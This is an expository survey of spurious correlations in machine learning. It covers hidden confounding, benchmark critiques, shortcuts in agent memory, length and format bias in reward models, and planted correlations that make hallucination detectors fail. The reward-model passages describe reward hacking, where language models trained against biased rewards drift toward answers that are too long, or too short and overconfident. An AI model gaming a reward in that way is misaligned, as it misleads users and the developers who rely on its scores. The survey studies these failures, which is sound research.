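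The causal slope is the right one for deciding whether to raise a patient's dose, but it isn't enough by itself to predict the patient's recovery well. Suppose a new hospital has patients of severity 12, and one of them gets a dose of 14 and has a recovery score of 0. A line with the causal slope, drawn through the average of the training data, predicts 16. The pooled line predicts about 1, because high doses went with severe illness in the training data.

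One solution is to give the model each hospital's average dose. The regression then gives recovery = 14 + dose − 2 × average dose, which is exact for all four hospitals. But this fails if a hospital gives high doses for reasons other than severity. If the new hospital's patients had severity 0 and an average dose of 14, the formula would predict an average recovery score of 0, when the actual average would be 24.

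A feature that tracks severity directly, such as the number of earlier admissions, avoids this problem. Earlier admissions have no effect on recovery in this example, so a model restricted to causes would exclude them. But they are useful as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a hidden cause. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, information about the environment was enough to recover the right direction, a proxy improved the predictions further, and access to the hidden cause gave the best predictions.

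This shows that hidden confounding could explain the results on real data, but the evidence that it does is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the environment reveals about the label once the features are known. For seven of the eight data sets, their estimate is about 2, which is impossible because a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information. Their other estimates for the same data sets imply values between 0.02 and 0.42. Even accurate values wouldn't show that a hidden common cause was responsible, because the environment could affect the label directly, as when a state changes who qualifies for a benefit. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest what the hidden causes might be.

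They also offer a proof that models should learn relations specific to each environment instead of one relation for all of them. The proof relies on the claim that, under hidden confounding, a model's features are as informative about the label in the pooled data as they are on average within the environments. This can't be true in general. Suppose nearly all patients in one hospital get a high dose and die, while nearly all in another get a low dose and recover. The dose then predicts death almost perfectly in the pooled data, but hardly at all within either hospital.

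### When a non-causal feature does harm

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at the three data sets where using every feature helped most. The relation to the label changed most between environments for many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, and hardly changed for many of the non-causal ones. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misidentified the causes or missed some confounders, and that the result doesn't count against causal theory.

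Nastl and Hardt don't claim that it does. They say the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that its supporters should produce real data sets where causal methods succeed. The two sides therefore agree on much of the explanation but disagree about what to do when the relevant causes are partly unknown.

To show when causal features would win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome with one causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

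y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

In training, s was 1. The model with every feature did better when s was also 1 in the test data, but the model with only x did better when s was −1, which reversed the correlation. Because r and x enter the equation in the same way, the simulation measures how much a reversal hurts performance regardless of which features are causes.

The same equation shows how far a correlation must weaken before it does harm. If x and r are independent, leaving out r adds an error proportional to s², while keeping r with its training weights adds one proportional to (1 − s)².

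| Strength of the correlation in new data (s) | Added error if r is kept | Added error if r is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 (no correlation) | 1 | 0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 4 | 1 |

Keeping the non-causal features is better as long as the correlation retains more than half its strength. If the correlation fully reverses, keeping them adds four times as much error as leaving them out.

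Nastl and Hardt's own simulations fit this pattern. They shifted the causes, the effects, the label and confounders by increasing amounts. Using every feature gave the best accuracy unless the shift was large and confined to the effects of the label. Colour-and-shape simulations, by contrast, usually reverse the correlation completely, as in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

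Real correlations can reverse as well. Nastl and Hardt describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. In the training data, asthma patients were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Sending them home as low-risk patients would remove the treatment that had protected them. Asthma is a plausible cause of death from pneumonia, so restricting the model to causal features wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The model also needed to account for treatment.

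### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shifts

If most benchmarks contain only mild shifts, they can't show whether a method protects against a reversal. Doubts about special methods began with images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image data sets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results.

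Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such data sets are the wrong test. On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models fall near a rising line when we plot one accuracy against the other.

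In the cow and camel example, the classifier that uses the ground is more accurate in training than the one that uses shape. It is also more accurate in a new environment if the correlation weakens only a little, so the line rises. If the correlation reverses, it becomes the less accurate of the two, and the line falls. A benchmark with a steadily rising line therefore provides no evidence that relying on the shortcut does harm.

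Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a correlation must either reverse or become much noisier in the new data. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for data sets where an outside event, such as a pandemic, changed the correlations. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also found harmful correlations in Civil Comments, a set of about 2 million comments from news sites.

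If this is right, IRM's poor results on the standard benchmarks are only weak evidence of how it would handle a reversal. But most of these benchmarks use shifts that researchers thought realistic, such as a change of hospital or region, so the fact that they contain no harmful shifts is also some evidence that such shifts are uncommon.

However, an average over a whole test set can hide worse performance on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which better in-distribution models did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set. A search like this will pick out some examples by chance, so the result is most convincing when the examples in a group share recognizable content.

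A falling line doesn't prove that models rely on shortcuts either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant nuisance features can also produce one.

### Which facts about the shift decide the matter

Nastl and Hardt suggest why using every feature works so well. They say that if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, with no combination of values missing from any of them, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when one region has more old people than another. It can fail if the weights also depend on the label. In the cow example, every combination of animal, shape and ground occurs both before and after the reversal, but the best classifier changes completely.

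The most important question is therefore whether the new environment has a different mix of people or a different relation between their features and the label. If only the mix changes, a model that has learned the relation well should keep every useful feature. If the relation changes, we need to know which part of it changed. A proxy remains useful when its hidden cause becomes more or less common, but only as long as it still tracks that cause in the same way. For example, the number of earlier admissions would no longer indicate severity in the same way if a hospital began treating more of its severely ill patients at home.

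Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. Nastl and Hardt cite a model that was trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and became much less accurate when the hospital changed its information system in 2008. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily quantity counted as one feature.

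The number of features involved may matter too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that methods for removing spurious correlations suit data sets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, where a simple spurious signal changes a lot. They are less suited to subtle changes spread over many features, as in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark.

The choice also depends on how much harm a rare failure would do. A hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid a disaster after a policy change, while a business that can retrain its model every month might prefer the higher average.

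### Learning the new correlation without labels

When nobody knows in advance how a correlation will change, it may be possible to measure it in the new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives a method that needs only unlabelled examples from that environment. The method starts with a model that uses stable features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. It uses that model's predictions as provisional labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in the new environment, and corrects for the mistakes in those provisional labels.

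The coloured digits show how the correction works. Shape is right 75% of the time, and colour matches the label in an unknown share q of the new images. If shape and colour err independently given the label, colour agrees with the prediction from shape in this share of images:

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

We can count how often shape and colour agree without knowing any labels. If they agree in 30% of the images, q must be 10%, so the colour correlation has been reversed. A classifier that predicts the opposite of what colour used to indicate is then 90% accurate, compared with 75% for shape alone. In principle, even a stable model barely better than chance would work, but we would need far more images. If shape were right only 51% of the time, the share of agreement would lie between 49% and 51% whatever q was.

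The method depends on the stable and unstable features being independent given the label within each environment. A necessary feature like "not" generally violates this condition. In the restaurant grammar's positive reviews, "was" always appears with "delicious" and "wasn't" with "disappointing". The condition is also doubtful for health records, where many features share causes such as age.

The method also needs a stable feature to start from, and there may not be one if a hidden cause shifts between environments. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training remained competitive with this method on a real medical data set that wasn't built for the problem.

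## Agent memory and reward models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned one task from one labelled data set. A large language model learns from a vast amount of general text and can take on a new task from instructions alone. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues gave three reasons to hope that such models would handle necessary features like "not". Large models represent many grammatical constructions well. They can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt rather than from a biased data set. A prompt can also guide them, for instance by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

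### Three patterns in an agent's memory

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching an online shop and comparing products. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and retrieve those most similar to the current task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines what happens when these notes contain spurious correlations. A stored correlation outlasts the conversation it came from, and an agent that acts on it may write new notes that seem to confirm it.

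The study covers three patterns:

- Explicit confounding, where the records include the common cause. In simulated household tasks, agents that have to cool something tend to visit the fridge early and to succeed. The correlation between visiting the fridge first and succeeding is 0.62, but it drops to 0.03 after conditioning on the type of task.
- Unmeasured confounding, where the records omit the common cause. Sellers with large marketing budgets tend to call their products "premium" and also to stock products that meet common requirements. The catalogue doesn't list budgets, so "premium" seems to predict a successful purchase.
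- Collider bias, which is a case of selection. A product can reach the top three search results because it is cheap or because it matches the request. If the memory returns only top-ranked products, price and fit become correlated.

Explicit and unmeasured confounding have the same causal graph, a fork, and differ only in whether anyone recorded the common cause. The study has no category for necessary features, although some of the features in its examples are nearly necessary. For example, an agent has to go to the fridge to cool a tomato, so only the timing of the visit is plausibly irrelevant.

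The correlation in the collider example also runs in the wrong direction. Suppose half of all products are cheap and, independently, half match the request, and a product reaches the top results if it is cheap or matches. Every expensive product in the top results then matches, but only half of the cheap ones do, so a low price is evidence against a match. Yet in the benchmark, "yes" is the spurious answer to whether a cheap, top-ranked product meets a requirement. An agent that says "yes" may be repeating a pattern in its notes, but this kind of selection wouldn't produce that pattern.

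### How often the agents followed the patterns

The benchmark draws on household tasks, school science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. It contains 21,972 pairs of variables that are correlated without one causing the other, nearly half of them from shopping. The researchers put records containing these correlations into the agents' memories and asked questions that invite the spurious answer. They report a "spurious reasoning ratio", which is roughly how often an agent follows the spurious correlation.

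The table gives this ratio before and after their remedy, averaged over the four data sets and four memory systems:

| Pattern | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3.6-27B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confounding | 46% → 26% | 51% → 32% | 60% → 41% |
| Unmeasured confounding | 57% → 37% | 59% → 40% | 68% → 48% |
| Collider bias | 43% → 24% | 57% → 39% | 60% → 42% |

Unmeasured confounding has the highest average ratio for all three models, but the order of the patterns varies from case to case. On the household tasks with a memory system called A-Mem, Llama relied on it most (48.3%) and Mistral relied on it least (36.9%, against 58.6% for collider bias). The ratios measure how often agents rely on a pattern, not how many tasks they fail as a result.

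Memory also made the agents better at their original tasks. With A-Mem, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 37% to 58%, while its spurious ratios rose from 11–14% to 42–52%. The study concludes that memory amplifies spurious patterns, but the planted patterns appeared only in the memory records, so an agent without memory never saw them. A fairer comparison would give that agent the same records in its prompt.

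### A remedy for each pattern

The remedy, CAMEL, works on the vectors that represent the stored notes, and it treats the three patterns differently.

To handle explicit confounding, CAMEL removes what the notes from one step have in common. A step is one interaction with the memory, during which the task and the room stay the same. If two notes have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), the shared 5 reflects the context, and subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). In practice, CAMEL subtracts the average of the notes already written in that step, so it stores the first note of each step unchanged.

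The same subtraction works for an unmeasured cause if it stays constant within a step. For causes that change between steps, CAMEL searches for directions in which notes from different steps differ much more than notes from the same step. It then ranks retrieved notes lower if they depend strongly on those directions.

An agent that keeps only notes from successful tasks creates a selected sample, which can introduce collider bias. CAMEL addresses this by storing every note that doesn't duplicate an existing one, whether or not the task succeeded. If the retrieval system filters by outcome, CAMEL can fetch extra notes from the unfiltered memory.

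The ratios fell by 18 to 20 points for every pattern and model, and Llama's average accuracy on the original tasks rose from 61% to 70%. Tests with parts of CAMEL switched off suggest that the patterns need different tools. Removing the subtraction mainly worsened explicit confounding, while removing the reordering mainly worsened unmeasured confounding. On the household tasks with A-Mem, a cruder way of finding the directions raised the ratio for unmeasured confounding from 29.0% to 41.2%, but raised the ratio for explicit confounding only from 12.7% to 14.8%.

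The evidence for the collider remedy is weaker. None of these tests removed the storage rule on its own, so we can't tell how much it contributed. In all four of the study's worked examples, the selection also happens when the agent retrieves notes, and a storage rule can't prevent that.

### Length and format in reward models

A reward model scores answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people, or another model, have picked the better one. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. In the usual formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

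1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are their scores. A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

Long, neatly formatted answers win more of these comparisons, so a reward model can learn to score length and formatting directly. Whether these features are relevant depends on the question. Three extra paragraphs don't improve the answer to "What is the capital of France?", but instructions for assembling a bookcase need enough words to cover every step. Formatting is relevant when someone asks for a table.

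Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, treat length and formatting as spurious for every question. In their causal graph, an answer's true quality depends only on the question and on attributes such as accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the attributes that matter, and then adds two kinds of training pair:

- A causal pair consists of an answer and a rewritten version in which one attribute is better or worse, for example because the rewrite introduces a factual error. The rest should change as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
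- A neutral pair consists of two answers attached to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to give them equal scores, however much they differ in length or style.

This method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features. The neutral pairs also impose a weaker constraint than the causal graph does. They train the model to give length no weight when both answers are irrelevant, but not when an answer is relevant, so the model can still learn to reward length where it helps.

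Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. These are the accuracies for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
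| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Crome had the best average in all six combinations of three base models and two scoring methods. It did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of them and on hard chat in three, so its advantage comes mostly from safety and reasoning.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant comments. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Compared with RewardBench, accuracy still fell by a relative 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM. Much of Crome's lead on the altered text was therefore already there on the original text. These changes involve irrelevant features, so the benchmark can't show whether Crome treats length correctly when a question needs a long answer.

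Every version of Crome that included any kind of neutral pair beat the version with causal pairs alone. Pairs with an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best pairs came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style.

### Later corrections and their side effects

Several other methods also reduce the influence of length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies independence penalties like those in the product-review experiments. Both the conditional and the unconditional penalties worked better than subtracting points for length, so the result doesn't show which causal graph is right. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal parts of the representation, which made scores less sensitive to the length of answers to mathematical problems.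 *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares rewrites that have the same content but different lengths, and reports that its models showed no preference for either length.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead adjusts individual neurons while the reward model is in use. It handles five biases at once and chooses among 16,807 combinations of settings. Correcting a bias that developers have already dealt with can make it worse. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one reward model had already been trained to have no length bias, and a further correction raised the bias, measured as a rank correlation, from 0.37 to 0.44.

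Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word fragments). The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty affected neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

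One possible reason is that length was partly necessary. Qualifications take up space, and a model trained to be brief may drop them first. Lamparth and colleagues give the more general explanation that shortcuts are correlated with one another and with quality, so when one stops increasing the reward, training pushes the model towards the others.

A benchmark of fixed answers can miss a bias that a correction has shifted elsewhere. Two corrected reward models might give identical scores to every answer in the benchmark but different scores to very short, confident answers that it lacks. If those answers score highly, training will lead a language model to produce them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if we know the true quality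 of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded.

They recommend testing reward models on the answers those models favour, and recording changes in length, confidence and flattery. One way is to generate many answers and pick the one the reward model scores highest. Srivastava and colleagues did this with up to 32 answers per question. With 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 22%, with ties in the rest. This is better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, but an overall preference doesn't show whether some other bias grew.

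### Planted surnames and confident false answers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted correlations in training text to study hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained language models on short biographies of half of them. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random, so a higher ρ meant a stronger correlation.

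They then asked the model where people were born. Some were in the training data. Others had the same names but with a different middle name, so the model could not know anything about them. A hallucination detector has to tell the two groups of answers apart. Most detectors used signs of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Another was a linear classifier that takes the model's internal representation as input.

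Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most did poorly. The same happened when the team added the invented biographies to the training of SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Correlations between an attribute and the wording of a question had a similar effect. One detector was nearly perfect without such a correlation, but its performance collapsed when the correlation was strong.

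In this invented world, guessing a new person's birth city from their surname would be right at least 90% of the time if ρ is 0.9. The model's confidence in such a guess is therefore reasonable, but it is a misleading sign of knowledge. A detector that measures confidence can't distinguish facts the model remembers from guesses with good statistical support.

Wang and colleagues make a similar point with a simplified mathematical model. In some regions of the input space, one label is correct 99% of the time, and in the rest the label is random. A model that generalizes well has high confidence throughout the predictable regions, even on examples outside its training data. If it had only memorized its training examples, it would have low confidence on everything else, so its hallucinations would be easy to detect, but it would be useless for new cases.

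Training models to say "I don't know" did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. The effect was similar in models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often names and terms in the question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the answer. One question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". "Computer scientist" is much more strongly associated with the wrong answer (0.0785 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the right one (0.0099).

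GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 were among the models that gave more confident and consistent answers when the association was stronger. That alone isn't a fault, because strongly associated answers may also be right more often. Detectors also got worse as the association grew, which is more direct evidence of a problem. Most were barely better than chance in the fifth of cases where the association was strongest. Wang and colleagues showed this decline in detection only for two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B.

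### Whether scale, examples and reasoning help

The surname experiment does not support the hope that larger models rely less on shortcuts. But it covers only a tenfold range of sizes, all tiny by current standards, and a surname is an irrelevant feature, whereas Joshi and colleagues' hope was about necessary ones. Progress on necessary features is clearer. GPT-4 did far better than BERT on the HANS test of word overlap, although it still made errors.

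Putting examples in the prompt avoids the biases of a training set only if the examples are themselves unbiased. The notes that an agent retrieves act as examples in its prompt, and in *The Trap of Trajectory* they improved performance but also introduced new shortcuts. Someone who writes five examples by hand can check that the word "not" appears with every label, but nobody checks the thousands of notes that an agent writes for itself.

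The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is indirect. The agents in the memory study reasoned between actions and still followed the planted patterns, but the study didn't compare them with agents that answered immediately. The study also tested DeCoT, a method for removing bias from written reasoning, by replacing names and other entities in the text. With Llama and A-Mem, this lowered the ratio for explicit confounding from 58.9% to 43.7% in long conversations, where the common cause often appears as a name. In online shopping, it raised the ratio from 34.6% to 43.2%.

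## How to find out which kind of feature one has

The researchers added the correlations to the agent memory benchmark themselves, so they knew the cause of each one. In an ordinary data set, one has to work out which kind each feature is. One can test the existing data, change the feature and see what happens, or find out how the data were collected.

### Tests on observed data

Kaur and colleagues give a short sequence of tests to determine which of their four relations an attribute has to the label. The tests require several environments in which the attribute behaves differently.

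- **Correlation test.** If the attribute and the label are uncorrelated, the attribute is independent.
- **Label test.** Take examples with the same value of the attribute. If the labels have the same distribution in every environment, the attribute is selected.
- **Input test.** Take examples with the same attribute and the same label. If the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, the attribute is label-caused. If not, it is confounded.

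The tests follow from a causal graph in which the environment affects the attribute. If the label also causes the attribute, the attribute is a collider, so conditioning on it makes the label and the environment dependent and the label test fails. Conditioning on the label as well blocks the path from the environment to the real features, so the input test passes. Under confounding, conditioning on the label opens a path between them, so the input test fails too.

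In the review example, a review is helpful if it gives details or is about a book. In one environment, only book reviews are positive, while in the other, sentiment is unrelated to product type. The picture archive keeps every typical photograph but only one in nine of those showing cows on sand or camels on grass. Grass is more common in one environment than in the other.

| Example | Label test | Input test | Result |
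|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 80% and 90% of red digits have the label "high" | red "high" digits have the same shapes in both | label-caused |
| Reviews | 100% and 75% of positive reviews are helpful | 50% and 67% of helpful positive reviews give details | confounded |
| Picture archive | 90% of grass photographs show cows in both | not needed | selected |

Only the input test matters for choosing a penalty, because label-caused and selected attributes both require conditional independence. This helps because the label test fails if the selection rule differs between environments, as it does in Kaur and colleagues' own artificial data with selection.

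The sequence assumes that the data include every attribute and that all the attributes correlated with the label are the same kind. If the digits also differ in angle between environments and nobody recorded the angle, red "high" digits will look different in the two environments. Colour will then appear to be confounded when it is label-caused.

The environments also have to differ in the right way. If book reviews are always positive and the environments differ only in the share of reviews about books, the label test passes, because all positive reviews and half of the negative ones are helpful in both environments. The sequence would then classify sentiment as selected, and the resulting conditional penalty would push the model to ignore the details.

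The tests don't work when the environments differ in their real features. In the toy photographs, each environment contains different trucks, so trucks in the same lighting look different and the input test fails whatever the origin of the correlation. Lighting would then seem confounded, and training with the penalty for that case gave clearly lower accuracy on that task than training with the correct one. Kaur and colleagues conclude that in this general case a person has to supply the relation between the attribute and the label. The sequence of tests also can't identify a necessary feature like "not", because their graph assumes that no attribute causes the label.

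### What a drop on removal proves

UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, changes the feature instead of only observing it. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. It proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then selected the ten that scored best on strength of association and frequency.

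GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. A classifier "exploits" the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Pattern | Associated label | Average drop, in points |
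|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 15.0 |
| More than half of the words shared | entailment | 13.2 |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 11.4 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 11.1 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 7.9 |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 7.4 (failed the test) |

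Of the ten patterns, the last has the strongest association with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure to reach significance as a sign that models don't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But the drop is nearly as large as the one for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples for a significant result.

A model that rightly uses a necessary feature would also react to its removal, so what a drop in performance shows depends on the edit. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about compounding, and a model that uses "not" correctly should change its prediction when that word is removed.

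| Edit | Correct label | Model that reads "not" in context | Model that relies on "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | changes | changes its answer | changes its answer |
| Rephrase as "will stay the same" | stays | keeps its answer | changes its answer |
| Keep "not" but alter the rest so that the contradiction disappears | changes | changes its answer | keeps its answer |

Simple deletion can't distinguish the two models. UNMASK uses the kind of edit in the second row, which would cause no drop in a perfect model, so a drop does reveal a fault, but it is less clear which one. A model's confidence may fall after a paraphrase because it can't interpret the synonym, even if it never relied on shared words to predict entailment.

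The size of the drops is also uncertain, because about 6% of the rewrites had changed the label after all. If the same rate holds for each pattern, a model that gave the correct new label for those 6% could show a drop of up to 6 points without any shortcut. That is about half of the smallest drop for word overlap and most of the drop for negation. GPT-4o also removes patterns together when several occur in one example. The three measures of overlap often occur together, so their drops aren't separate effects, and Ravuru and Srivastava describe each drop as an upper bound.

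Even a precise measurement would show only how the model behaves, not which kind of feature it uses. In the online comments, removing insults lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, and removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49.4. UNMASK lists both as shortcuts, and only a person judging what makes a comment toxic can tell them apart.

### Sentences with several causal words

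One could instead estimate each word's effect on the true label and treat words with small effects as irrelevant. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", replacing "excellent" hardly affects the label because "marvelous" still makes the review positive. In reviews of Kindle books, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had as many positive words as negative ones, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. A threshold on the effect could therefore discard words that do express sentiment.

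They use the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS) instead, and estimate them without edited texts. This requires monotonicity, the assumption that a word only ever pushes the label in one direction. Let a be the probability of a positive label with the word and b the probability without it, in the same context. For a positive word:

- effect = a − b
- PN = (a − b) / a
- PS = (a − b) / (1 − b)

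Some invented probabilities show what this changes:

| Rest of the sentence | b | a | Effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| contains other praise | 80% | 98% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

A word's effect shrinks when the sentence contains other praise. Only PS solves this problem, because it measures the effect against the room left for improvement and so stays high. PN shrinks with the effect, as it should, since no single word is necessary in a sentence full of praise.

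The monotonicity assumption also excludes the features that are hardest to classify, such as "not", which makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. When a word's effect is opposite to the assumed direction, the formulas give negative numbers, which can't be probabilities. Cheng and colleagues remove the words with the lowest scores before retraining, so they would probably remove "not". They acknowledge that words such as "not", "never" and "hardly" may violate the assumption, but expect this in only a few sentences.

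Ranking words by PN and PS alone did not always identify spurious words better than ranking them by effects. When Cheng and colleagues used PN and PS, 39.3% of the words they removed from film reviews were truly spurious, compared with 34.8% using effects. On the Kindle reviews the figures were 45.4% and 44.5%, a difference of one word in 119, and a random choice from the 270 candidate words would have given 44%. On one set of toxic comments, PN and PS did worse than effects, with 28.9% against 42.1%. They did better than effects on all four data sets once a second model had learned from words that people had already labelled as causal or spurious, but the method was supposed to provide that information itself.

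*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* estimates the same quantities for the features inside a classifier by switching each one off and measuring the change in the classifier's output. This shows how necessary a feature is for the prediction, not for the true label. A shortcut the classifier relies on heavily would score high, so the method also reweights the training examples to weaken such shortcuts.

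### A chest drain, from graph to remedy

Knowledge of how the data arose can settle questions that the tests leave open. Take the drain that shows up on X-rays of patients already treated for a collapsed lung. The disease changes how the lung looks, and it also leads doctors to insert the drain:

lung appearance ← disease → drain

The drain is label-caused and the task is anti-causal. Conditioning on the disease blocks the only path between the lung's appearance and the drain, so a conditional penalty is the right kind for this graph.

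A doctor would add two arrows to the graph, because a large collapse is more likely to need a drain than a small one, and the drain changes the lung by removing air. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung. Of the 40 with a large collapse, 36 get a drain, and of the 60 with a small one, 6 do. Large collapses then make up 86% of the cases with a drain and 7% of those without. A conditional penalty would push the model to score patients with and without a drain alike, and so to ignore the size of the collapse, which is a real sign of the disease.

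If the records include the size of the collapse, also conditioning on it would block that path, but not the drain's own effect on the lung. Balancing would require many X-rays of people who have a drain but no longer have a collapsed lung, and there may be few of these.

If the model is meant to find cases that doctors have not yet diagnosed, a simpler remedy is to train it on X-rays taken before treatment, since its future patients won't have drains. This removes both the shortcut and the effect of the treatment. Leaving out the patients with drains would be worse, because only 4 of the remaining 58 would have a large collapse, which would introduce a selection problem.

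Experts can also disagree about the graph. Kaur and colleagues mention scans in which patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and they class position as confounded. But serious illness can also make patients lie down, which would make position label-caused. If the disease causes the real features in the scan, this disagreement is harmless because conditional independence is then valid for both relations.

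### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Published benchmarks rank methods differently, so they are a poor guide to choosing one when the kind of feature remains unclear. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting (DFR), was the second worst on NICO++, another set of photographs. DFR retrains only a network's last layer, using groups of equal size.

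Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar reversal in text. DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on online comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, but did no better than ordinary training on language inference. A version of product of experts did best on HANS, a language inference test, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, but reached only 64.7% on the comments.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. They measure the difficulty by training one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on small groups:

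K = log ( probability the reweighted model gives to the correct labels of the worst group / probability the ordinary model gives to them )

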